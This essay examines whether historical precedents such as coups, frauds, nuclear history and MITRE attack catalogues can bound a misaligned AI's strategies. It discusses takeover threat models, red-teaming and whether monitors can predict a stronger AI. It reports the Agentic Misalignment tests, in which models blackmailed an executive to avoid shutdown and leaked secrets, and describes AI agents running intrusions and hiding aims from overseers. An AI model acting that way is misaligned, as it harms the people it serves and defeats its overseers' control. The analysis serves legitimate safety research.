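# Whether human historical precedent can bound the strategies of a misaligned AI

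## The question, and four things a bound could mean

People who plan for the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use human history to picture how an AI system might gain power against its makers' wishes. They study coups, conquests, insurgencies, frauds, and how authoritarian rulers stay in office. People disagree about how much this record can establish. An AI might be able to use a strategy that appears nowhere in human history, and it might or might not be able to achieve something that no group of people has managed.

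A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes a laboratory case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. The larger worry is that far more capable systems could have goals that are wrong in the same way, and that people could lose control of them and find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain control. Experts disagree about this. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

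A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, by which steps, and against which defences. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the term implies an attacker, which some AI risks lack. In the scenarios considered here, the misaligned AI is the attacker. Red-teaming means testing a system or a defence by acting as its adversary or by provoking its failures. A red team might play an AI trying to evade a monitor. Such a test covers only what the team thinks to try. Bengio and colleagues warn that red-teaming can miss whole classes of risk, and that a team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

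### Why planners look to the past

Nobody has seen a misaligned AI take control of a government or an economy, so nobody can count how often it happens or study how it unfolds. Theory helps only partly, because arguments that a very capable AI would seize power typically do not spell out the physical steps, as Chin observes. They are meant to show that catastrophe is the default outcome, whatever the route. A past coup or fraud, by contrast, has actors, a sequence of steps and a known result. This makes it attractive as a precedent, which here means a past human action used as evidence about what an AI system might do.

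The habit is widespread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI's risks as hard to predict because the technology is broad and changes fast, and notes that many people have turned to analogies for guidance. It then proposes its own analogy, with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the Soviet spies who got into the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. He infers that an AI project with equally tight security would also leak its key ideas, that rivals would stay close behind, and that developers who put off safety work until the end would therefore have little time for it.

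Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because they provide a vocabulary, show what has failed before and make bold proposals thinkable. Forecasting what an adversary will do requires stronger evidence than these modest uses do. The works in the review acknowledge that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, that the record may be biased, and that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

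### Four claims that sound alike

The statement that history bounds what a misaligned AI could do can mean four different things.

Coverage is the claim that every strategy the AI would use is of a kind already on a list drawn from past cases. A defender who believes this can stop after working through the list. An upper limit is the claim that the AI could not achieve any result that no human group has achieved, whatever means it used. A lower limit is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could achieve at least what some human group has achieved. A base rate is how often something happened among past cases, used as a first estimate for a new one.

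Either coverage or the upper limit can hold when the other fails. An AI might commit only familiar kinds of fraud but run a hundred thousand of them at once. Every move would be on the list, yet the total could exceed what any human gang has ever taken. Another AI might steal an ordinary sum, within the upper limit, by a trick nobody has thought to list.

An argument for a lower limit can start from a single success, because whatever has happened is possible. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew the government of Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule, although Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 percent only six months before. A government can therefore be suddenly overthrown by its own armed forces despite a long democratic tradition and growing electoral support. Applying this to an AI requires the further premise that the AI could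 obtain what the officers had, above all soldiers who obeyed. Chin, who offers the coup as a parallel to a sudden loss of control, thinks it conceivable that an AI could orchestrate something similar by coordinating people remotely, but a lower limit needs a stronger claim than that. Even if the premise is true, the case doesn't show whether an AI would choose a coup, whether it would stop at one country, or what share of such plots succeed.

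An upper limit depends on a different premise, that whatever stopped people would also stop the AI. One possible obstacle is the need for willing helpers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators have had to rely on other people, and argues that this would no longer hold if AI performed the key functions of the state at the dictator's command. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about coups, which have traditionally needed many conspirators but might need only a small group with advanced AI, and it counts the AI system itself among the possible plotters. Both arguments are conjectures about systems more capable than those of 2025. But if the need for helpers is what has kept human power within its historical limits, those limits would not apply to a person or an AI that could do without them.

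A base rate requires a count of failures and successes under one rule, which a famous case cannot supply. Even a base rate does not set a limit, because an event that occurred in none of five hundred past cases is probably rare but may still be possible. The choice of rule can also decide the answer. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) is a threat model in which officials go on signing orders while AI infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. It borrows a definition from research on coups, under which AI systems can contribute to a coup, but their coordination alone does not make an event a coup. Under that definition, the paper's own scenario need not be counted as a coup, however much control the officials lose. The paper also notes that democracies today erode more often because executives enlarge their own powers than through classic coups. A planner who used the frequency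 of coups to estimate how often democracies fail would therefore get too low a number.

### Four levels of description

Whether a strategy is of a known kind also depends on how detailed the description is. Computer security has a standard set of three levels for describing the same behaviour, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its entry *Tactics Techniques and Procedures*. A tactic is the most general description, a technique is more detailed, and a procedure is more detailed still. Four levels are convenient for comparing human strategies with an AI's: the function of an act, its method, its technique and the single instance.

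In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned of a phone fraud that illustrates the four meanings. A grandparent gets a call from someone who sounds just like their grandson and says in a panic that he has wrecked a car, landed in jail and needs money. The caller has used AI to clone the grandson's voice from a short recording.

| Level | The fraud at this level | New in 2023? |
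|---|---|---|
| Function | Obtaining money by false identity | No |
| Method | Impersonating a relative in trouble | No |
| Technique | Speaking in a cloned voice | Yes |
| Instance | One call to one grandparent | Yes |

Whether a strategy is new depends on how specifically it is described. In an alert about scam calls that use cloned voices, the FTC assumed that its readers had heard of "grandparent scams", and one reader commented that somebody had tried the same thing on a pair of in-laws about five years earlier. MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023), a report on the alert, described voice clones as "one of the latest techniques" of swindlers. Both are right, because voice cloning is a new way to carry out an old scam.

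Whether a strategy is new is easy to answer at the two ends of the scale. Every instance is new, since no particular call has happened before, and hardly any function is, since people have been deceiving, stealing and seizing power for as long as there are records. Claims of novelty are more interesting at the middle levels, where they can turn out to be wrong. The level also matters for the phrase "out-of-distribution strategy", which researchers use for a strategy unlike those in the human record or in an AI's training data. The cloned voice was an out-of-distribution technique for carrying out an ordinary method.

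Some safety rules already use this distinction without specifying the level of description. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, an AI model reaches the "High" tier if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the "Critical" tier if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". The High tier requires safeguards and security controls, while the Critical tier halts further development until these meet a stricter standard. Under these definitions, the cloned voice in the telephone fraud would amplify an existing pathway if described by its method, but open a new one if described by its technique.

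Whether a defence still works when the adversary changes something depends on the level at which it operates. A family that relies on recognising one another's voices can catch a bad imitation, but a cloned voice defeats that defence. In 2023 the FTC therefore advised people not to trust the voice, but to hang up and call the relative on a number they already knew to be right. This check works at the level of the method, so it holds against a bad imitation, a perfect clone and any later technique, as long as the caller is still posing as someone the victim can reach.

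Other checks are less reliable than they seem. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* also suggests asking a question that only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have. But the page says that callers may have gathered personal details from social media or a relative's hacked email. The question is a good defence against an impostor who knows little about the person, but it becomes less effective as the impostor learns more.

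If the deceiver stops impersonating relatives and invents an identity with no real person behind it, the victim has nobody to ring back. Only the function, obtaining money by false identity, still has a precedent, so a useful defence has to work at that level. A delay on large payments might do so, since it does not depend on the story the victim has heard. The FTC notes that these callers ask for payment in ways that are difficult to reverse, so a delay would interfere with something they need, though it would also hold up many honest payments.

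The more generally we describe strategies, the easier it is to justify a claim that history covers them, but the less useful the claim is to a defender. "A misaligned AI might deceive people" is surely on any list drawn from history, and nobody can build a monitor from it. A list of techniques is specific enough to build from, but a single new technique makes it incomplete. Base rates also depend on how general the description is. Before voice-cloning software existed, the rate of fraud by cloned voice was zero, while fraud by people posing as relatives was already common enough to have a name.

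### Two expectations

People bring two opposed expectations to this evidence. The first is that AI will be continuous with what came before. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) states that "Historical analogies remind us that no true singularities exist." *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs a version of this view from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun argues that technological breakthroughs have led to countermeasures throughout history, and that no single move ends the contest. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever, will act like a spam filter. He also expects new advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

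According to the second expectation, the human record reflects human limitations, such as the need for accomplices, so a system without those limitations may use strategies that humans haven't. Some theorists add that an agent cleverer than its observers is inherently unpredictable to them.

Economists are having the same argument about jobs. Past automation brought hardship to displaced workers but strong long-run gains in real wages for many, which suggests that work may remain plentiful. Bengio and colleagues report that other economists think an AI able to outperform people at nearly every task could significantly lower wages and employment. Further study of past automation cannot settle this by itself, because economists disagree about whether AI belongs in the same category.

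Many positions in the debate combine the two expectations, for example by applying the first to methods and the second to scale. If the first applies to both methods and scale, the frauds and intrusions in which AI takes part, and the strategies AI systems find in experiments, should turn out to be known methods carried out with new techniques, with results that people have matched before. If the second applies to both, some of them should use new methods, and some should achieve what no human group ever has.

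## How AI threat models and red teams use history

People who write threat models and plan red-team exercises use historical precedents to persuade readers that a danger is real, to illustrate it, to estimate how likely it is, or to list what an attacker might do. One true case can be enough to persuade or illustrate, but an estimate needs a base rate, and a list of attackers' methods protects a defender only to the extent that it is complete. Published documents mostly use precedents to illustrate or list, and readers can easily mistake an illustration for an estimate or a complete list.

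### Six risks with one case each

For each of six catastrophic risks from AI, Chin draws a flowchart from a source of harm to the harm itself and describes one past event that resembles the risk. Chin selected the risks on current grounds rather than from history. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) are included because AI companies already test their models for the capabilities involved. The other three combine features such as intent and number of actors in different ways, and people increasingly regard them as credible threats.

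| Risk | Past case | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | US anthrax letters, 2001 (5 dead, 17 others infected) | A skilled attacker can kill with a biological agent | The attacker had expertise and advanced equipment, which AI may make less necessary |
| Cyber offence | Stuxnet, 2010 (reportedly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges lost) | Code can wreck industrial machinery | AI probably played no part |
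| Sudden loss of control | Chile's coup, 1973 | A covert, organised actor can quickly take over an established system | Humans did all of it |
| Gradual loss of control | US Flash Crash, 2010 (almost $1 trillion of market value erased in under half an hour) | Automation that took years to spread can fail in minutes | Nobody died or lost their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Ozone loss from refrigerator chemicals | Outsiders bear the cost | None stated |
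| Geopolitical conflict | The Cold War and its proxy wars | Great-power rivalry makes other conflicts worse | That race was ideological |

Most of these cases do not match the flowcharts they accompany. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a fictional story in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. The 1973 coup in Santiago involved nothing like those steps. In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, AI takes over paid work until people cannot afford what they need to live, whereas in the Flash Crash a single large sell order set off further selling by trading algorithms. The coup and the crash resemble the AI scenarios only in that someone seizes power or operators lose control of a system. They help readers believe that such things happen, but defenders could not learn from them which steps to block.

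The biological case is different because Chin takes the steps themselves from the past. Chin found no credible claims, as of September 2025, that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, and so treats AI as making the known route easier. This assumes that the known route covers what an attacker would do. That assumption depends on an absence of reports, and an attacker who had found a new route would have good reason to keep it secret. The assumption was a sensible basis for placing safeguards in 2025, but it gives little assurance about more capable models.

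Chin acknowledges most of these limits. Each flowchart represents one scenario out of many, and others may also be plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities and uses precedents only as illustrations.

### Many cases for one lesson, many lessons from one case

Writers who want to persuade sceptics often collect many historical examples, such as conquistadors who brought down empires, palace guards who turned on their emperors, and companies that cheated their inspectors. Many cite Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test, kept the engine clean during the test and let it pollute freely on the road. Anyone who doubts that a system could behave well only when observed has to explain this case.

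A pattern that appears in armies, car makers and royal courts probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, so a long list of cases is more useful than a single story. But the compilers choose cases because they ended badly, so they leave out the majority of palace guards, who never killed an emperor. A planner can learn no more about how often such disasters happen from a hundred cases chosen this way than from one.

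Nuclear history has the opposite problem, since researchers draw many lessons from a single case. Hatz sorts the 43 works in the review of the nuclear analogy into four groups: the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Three of the works look at the same few years and reach different conclusions about whether secrecy helps. Katja Grace finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success in trying to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies and concludes that secrecy would fail again. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn that secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

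All three may be right about the 1940s. But there has been only one nuclear age, so researchers cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of the war, the personalities or luck. Hatz adds that as AI has developed, researchers have shifted their comparisons from the discovery of fission to the later treaties and inspections, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can study it.

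These weaknesses matter less when the aim is to persuade. After the Second World War, American officials proposed that nations hand over their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but advocates of international control over AI still cite it because it shows that governments once took such an idea seriously.

A historical comparison can also be useful where it fails. Several works propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium, since both are physical and hard to make. But once developers have trained a model, they or a thief can release its weights, the numbers that make it work. Hatz reports that this has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. Copying the nuclear rules would leave this route open, but a planner would have a good chance of finding it by asking how chips differ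 from uranium.

### Catalogues of what attackers have done

Computer security has done the most to turn precedent into a list. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders behave once they target a computer network. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue grew out of exercises that MITRE ran from 2010 on part of its own network. One team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and they wrote the catalogue because they needed a common vocabulary for what real intruders did.

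The catalogue uses the standard levels of tactics, techniques and procedures. Its tactics are an intruder's immediate goals, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection, and some of its techniques have more specific sub-techniques. When someone reports a new behaviour, the editors can create a technique, add a sub-technique to an existing one, or widen an existing entry to cover it. They decide by asking whether defenders would detect or block the behaviour differently. They gave one way of hiding code inside a running program its own entry, but filed a well-known attack on website databases under the broader technique of exploiting public-facing software. Whether a behaviour counts as new therefore depends partly on what the editors think defenders will find useful.

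ATT&CK's editors draw mostly on public reports of past incidents, because they want defenders to spend their effort on threats they are likely to meet. They make some exceptions, chiefly for published red-team research, since intruders have been known to copy it. The catalogue is limited to what somebody noticed and disclosed. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of discovered incidents, and that far fewer reports exist for Mac and Linux systems than for Windows.

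The growth of MITRE's ATT&CK gives some idea of how much an earlier edition would have missed. The first public version, in May 2015, had 9 tactics (attackers' goals) and 96 techniques (ways to reach them). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the part of the October 2026 edition that covers business networks. Some of this growth reflects a wider scope, because the original dealt mainly with Windows and MITRE later added other systems. Still, the list of tactics has grown much less than the list of techniques, as one would expect if functions are old and techniques keep changing.

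Even ATT&CK's list of goals had a large gap. Until 2019 it had no tactic for destroying or disrupting a victim's systems, although sabotage was not a new idea. Its editors had based their categories on the adversaries they were watching, who mostly wanted to steal information. They added the tactic after a rise in ransomware and disk-wiping attacks.

The documentation for ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attacker behaviour, does not claim that the catalogue covers every attack. It states that ATT&CK "is not intended to provide a checklist" and that defending against every entry is unrealistic. A defender who can detect one procedure for a technique may still miss another that gets the same result. The documentation also distinguishes two kinds of exercise. In adversary emulation, a team uses intelligence about a known group to copy its behaviour. In red teaming, as defined there, the team adopts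 an attacker's mindset without such intelligence, and can use the catalogue to see what common defences already catch and then look for something else. A record of past attacks can therefore confine an exercise to known behaviour or help a team go beyond it, depending on how the team uses it.

### Attacks on AI, and attacks with AI

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts one of its cases, in which Microsoft's red team studied an internal model from the outside in 2020 until the team could get it to approve requests for computing resources that it should have denied. In such cases, people attack the AI. Such a catalogue can help protect a model from people who try to steal or trick it, but it wasn't made to describe what a misaligned model might do by itself.

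ATLAS also includes some techniques that attackers have not yet used in real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a label that grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Defenders can therefore prepare for some attacks before criminals try them, but only for attacks that researchers have already thought of.

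The editors have also tried to shorten the delay between an incident and its entry, which helps later targets but not the first victims. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report monthly releases and a new procedure for analysing major incidents quickly. They credit a collaboration with companies, which began in 2024 and finished a phase in April 2026, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The entire catalogue contained 112 in September 2025. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, gives an example of the work. After a series of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, MITRE's analysts matched the events to ATLAS entries and identified the techniques the attackers depended on.

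*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study recorded 13,873 actions, all of which fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This looks at first like strong evidence for coverage.

But the method partly determined the result. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to match, then assigned what they saw to the available categories. A strange action that they could not describe clearly would probably have been left out. Broad categories also made matches easier. The most common one, "Develop Capabilities", applied to 69 percent of the accounts and could cover almost any new malicious program.

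The same study also found an important omission from the catalogue. The most dangerous actor in the data ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It scored 100 on the researchers' 0-to-100 risk scale but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors rated medium risk and fewer than several rated low risk. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.27, between the number of techniques an actor used and its risk score. The espionage actor stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an intrusion and decide for itself what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this in June 2026.

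A defender who relies on a complete catalogue of separate actions can therefore still misjudge the danger, because the danger lies in how fast and in what combination someone performs them. An AI that commits only familiar frauds but runs a hundred thousand at once poses this problem. Editors can partly repair it. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, though only after the breach had happened.

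Counts like these are also the nearest thing in this literature to an estimate. Of the 832 accounts, 54, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move from one compromised computer to others on the same network. That share covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could document, so it isn't a base rate for AI-assisted attackers in general. Behaviour also changed between the first and second halves of the year, as the development of attack tools fell by 12 percent and searching for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent. All of these figures concern people who asked an AI for help, so they provide almost no evidence about how often a misaligned AI would attempt the same things unprompted.

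### Scenarios that cast the AI as a person

Other planners borrow a method from the past without drawing on historical cases. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues note that specialists in terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics have to prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know. They adopt the scenario exercise from those fields. They choose a threat, write a plausible story about it, ask how the US government would detect and respond to it, and look for gaps. They apply this method to an AI that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to make biological weapons.

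The story of the escaping AI names no precedent, but the AI in it behaves much like a person engaged in office politics. A company lets its AI take over much of its research because it fears its competitors. The AI wins the staff's trust with useful discoveries, then helps its allies inside the company argue that they should have more power and that the people who want stronger safety measures deserve less. Wasil and colleagues say in a footnote that their scenarios are illustrative and do not cover every way a threat could appear. Readers judge whether a scenario is plausible by what they know of people, so the need for plausibility tends to pull scenarios toward human precedent even when nobody cites any.

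Red-team tests can have the same bias. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) explicitly modelled the scenarios in Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* on the "insider threat", the security term for a trusted employee who turns against an employer. They tested 16 models from several developers, giving each one a harmless business goal at a fictional company and letting it read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

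Many models resorted to blackmail. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

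The experiment showed that models with harmless goals can choose to harm the people they work for. This was open to dispute before, and a handful of runs would have been enough to settle it. The numbers are less useful as forecasts, because the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler ways for the model to reach its goal. They also acknowledged that making the affair so conspicuous may have prompted the model to use the information, and they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

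A test like this was unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar strategy, because the model could act only through email and the designers had given it one obvious form of leverage. The blackmail rate counts only blackmail, so a model that pursued the same end in a way the researchers had not anticipated would lower the rate and look safer. A low score could mean that the model was harmless, that it had recognised the test, or that it would have used a method the test did not offer.

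A high score also has more than one explanation. Language models learn from human writing, in which a threatened employee who discovers a compromising secret often uses it. A model might blackmail the executive because it is continuing a familiar plot, or because it searched for whatever would keep it running and found that blackmail would work. These explanations lead to considerably different predictions about what the model would do if blackmail were impossible. A model that continues familiar plots would probably try another one, so a list of human misconduct would cover its behavior fairly well, but one that searches for whatever works may do something not on the list as soon as it finds a better option. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tests in which the familiar crimes are unavailable or wouldn't help the model, and few scenarios based on human insiders meet that condition.

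### Testing an analogy before using it

Some planners explain why they chose their comparisons. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which looks for ways to govern AI systems that companies use internally, considers seven other kinds of regulated product and research, including experimental aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors. It then concentrates on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these most resemble AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Stating these criteria makes it much easier for readers to dispute the choice of precedents.

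The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May developed a fuller procedure in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book for government officials who use history under pressure. They advise officials to start with the present and separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. Officials should then write down how any past case that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs, before drawing a lesson from it. The order matters because people tend to draw a lesson from a vivid story first and then notice the likenesses that support it.

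The Chilean coup, Chin's parallel for a sudden loss of control, is a good candidate for this treatment. People know from the espionage campaign that an AI agent can now carry out much of a computer intrusion without human direction. It is unclear whether anyone would notice an AI preparing something larger. People presume that soldiers, or armed machines, would obey it.

| Point of comparison | Chile, 1973 | A misaligned AI | Verdict |
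|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Officers coordinated covertly | It would have to hide its aims from developers and monitors | Alike |
| Position | The armed forces were part of the state | It might already work inside the organisations it acted against | Partly alike |
| Force | Officers already commanded troops | It would first need people or machines that obeyed it | Different |
| Numbers | Each officer could be in one place | It might run many copies | Different, in the AI's favour |
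| Vulnerability | Nobody could switch the officers off | Its developers might be able to | Different, in the defenders' favour |
| Duration | Military rule lasted 17 years | Its rule might have no natural end | Unclear |

The similarities support only the narrow lesson that an organisation a state depends on can suddenly turn against it. The differences rule out most other lessons, mainly because the AI in the comparison commands no troops. The last row shows that the analogy could also understate the danger. Chile eventually returned to democracy, so a planner who used the coup to judge how bad the outcome could be might set the upper limit too low.

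Neustadt and May's procedure turns a loose comparison into questions that someone can investigate. In this case the most important are how past usurpers who began without an army persuaded other people's soldiers to follow them, and whether any did so without being there in person. But the procedure can't supply a row that nobody thinks of. An official in 1990 who compared coups with computer failures probably wouldn't have written "might run many copies".

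## Theoretical arguments for and against a bound

Some theorists think that planners will inevitably overlook some possibilities once an AI is cleverer than they are, because a less able mind cannot work out in advance what a more able one will do. Others reply that physics, scarce resources and the AI's own needs would still make much of its behaviour predictable. These arguments affect how much anyone can infer from historical cases such as coups and frauds, though they don't rely on any particular case.

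### Predicting a stronger player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference work Arbital, uses chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict all its moves.

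Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. The proof also assumes that predicting a decision takes the same ability as reaching it unaided, but a weak chess player can often predict a program's moves by running a copy of it.

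Even if the proof of unpredictability is sound, it does not refute the claim that human precedent covers a misaligned AI's strategies. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and a beginner can list them all. The beginner still loses to Deep Blue because the list doesn't show which move to expect or how to answer it. This kind of unpredictability makes a complete list less useful, but the list is still complete.

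Arbital also describes a thought experiment in which an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but probably better than the observer realised if Deep Blue does. People should therefore be slow to dismiss an AI's odd actions as mistakes when they know it is better than they are at the task.

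Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, compare predicting its behavior to predicting that of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that they could not predict Stockfish's moves but could easily predict that it would beat them. Similarly, they expect that the smarter an AI steering real-world events is, the harder its actions are to foresee and the safer it is to assume that it will reach its goal. This is an argument against using history to set an upper limit on what an AI could do, since its success would not depend on what any human group had managed before.

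People are confident that Stockfish would beat a human partly because chess programs have beaten humans in many games that began with equal forces. There is no such record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and the two sides would probably not start with equal forces.

### Starting without a queen

A much stronger player can lose from a bad enough position. The blogger titotal tested this against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Based on their ratings (about 1,100 for titotal and 3,549 for Stockfish), titotal's estimated chance of winning with equal pieces was one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 percent of the games, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces until the extra queen was decisive. Stockfish won about half the games without its two bishops and nearly all of them without one rook, where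 titotal needed around 50 games to win once.

titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always defeat intelligence. People who caught a misaligned AI early might have the world's armies on their side, while the AI still depended on them for electricity and computers. This reply supports an upper limit, but one set by the AI's starting position rather than by the historical record.

It is harder to say how large an imbalance is large enough than titotal's games suggest. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay that argues for such limits, estimates that the program AlphaZero would fall from a rating of about 3,500 to about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) provides a partial test. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong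 titled player to make a winning score over 30 fast games against the program Leela, which started without its queen while its opponent started without a knight. The essay's arithmetic implies a rating of at most about 2,300 for a program of AlphaZero's strength with this handicap, but Kaufman estimated Leela's performance at about 2,600.

Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 or so games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, but even then only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won the prize, by 20 games to 14. Stockfish's weakness against titotal was therefore partly specific to how Stockfish plays from behind. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur's analysis of a related version of Leela that its developers trained for handicap play, describes that version as beatable but more often than not able to overcome a huge disadvantage.

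Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every minute added to the clock, so time is a resource too. People resisting an AI might have months to think, or no time at all if it acted quickly. They would also have to know that a conflict had begun, as chess players do, but a misaligned AI would have reason to hide its aims until it had made up its disadvantage. titotal agrees that, outside chess, secret information, new technology and the chance to turn people against one another favour the cleverer side.

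In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) argues that the AI in their takeover story has to overcome a series of obstacles, many of which people could make harder. Companies could protect their models from theft, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI monitors could read a more capable system's messages. Other capable AI systems might also resist the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another instead. The size of humanity's handicap advantage thus depends partly on whether people can align the AI systems they would use for defence.

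### Solutions that people would not recognise

Coverage fails only if an AI uses a strategy that nobody put on the list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an AI cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This could happen because the AI is more intelligent than people, or because it searches among options that people find hard to explore. In the second case, the AI could surprise people even if it were less competent overall. This matters for present-day systems, because a defender can't assume that a clumsy AI will use only familiar methods.

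In the strong form, people could not recognise the strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not make sense to them, because the machine relies on relations between pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody yet knew. To judge the sketch, they would first need to learn some physics or see the machine running, and more time or a quicker mind would not be enough.

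If an AI had options of this kind, experts who read its plans would approve some of them without understanding what those plans would do. The example is limited, however, because people in the eleventh century knew what a cool house was and could have felt that the air conditioner worked. They understood the function and lacked only the technique and the method. Strong uncontainability is therefore a serious objection to coverage at the finer levels of description, but a much weaker one at the level of function. It also counts against an upper limit, because a new technique can produce results that no earlier technique could.

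Whether people can list every strategy depends on the setting as well as the AI. The entry *rich domain* calls a setting rich, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many irregular options for people to find all the best strategies and its known rules do not easily allow them to prove that some event is impossible. Neither is true of tic-tac-toe. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, which a computer can check in moments, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw within the rules, however intelligent the opponent is.

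Chess has too many positions for people to search, but its rules still limit what can happen. For example, a bishop never leaves the squares of its colour, whoever is playing. *logical game* distinguishes chess as an abstract game from a match between two players in a room, where one could bribe or drug the other, or move the pieces when nobody was looking. Even tic-tac-toe is rich in this sense when played in the real world, because a player could also act on the people, buildings and electrical equipment around the board.

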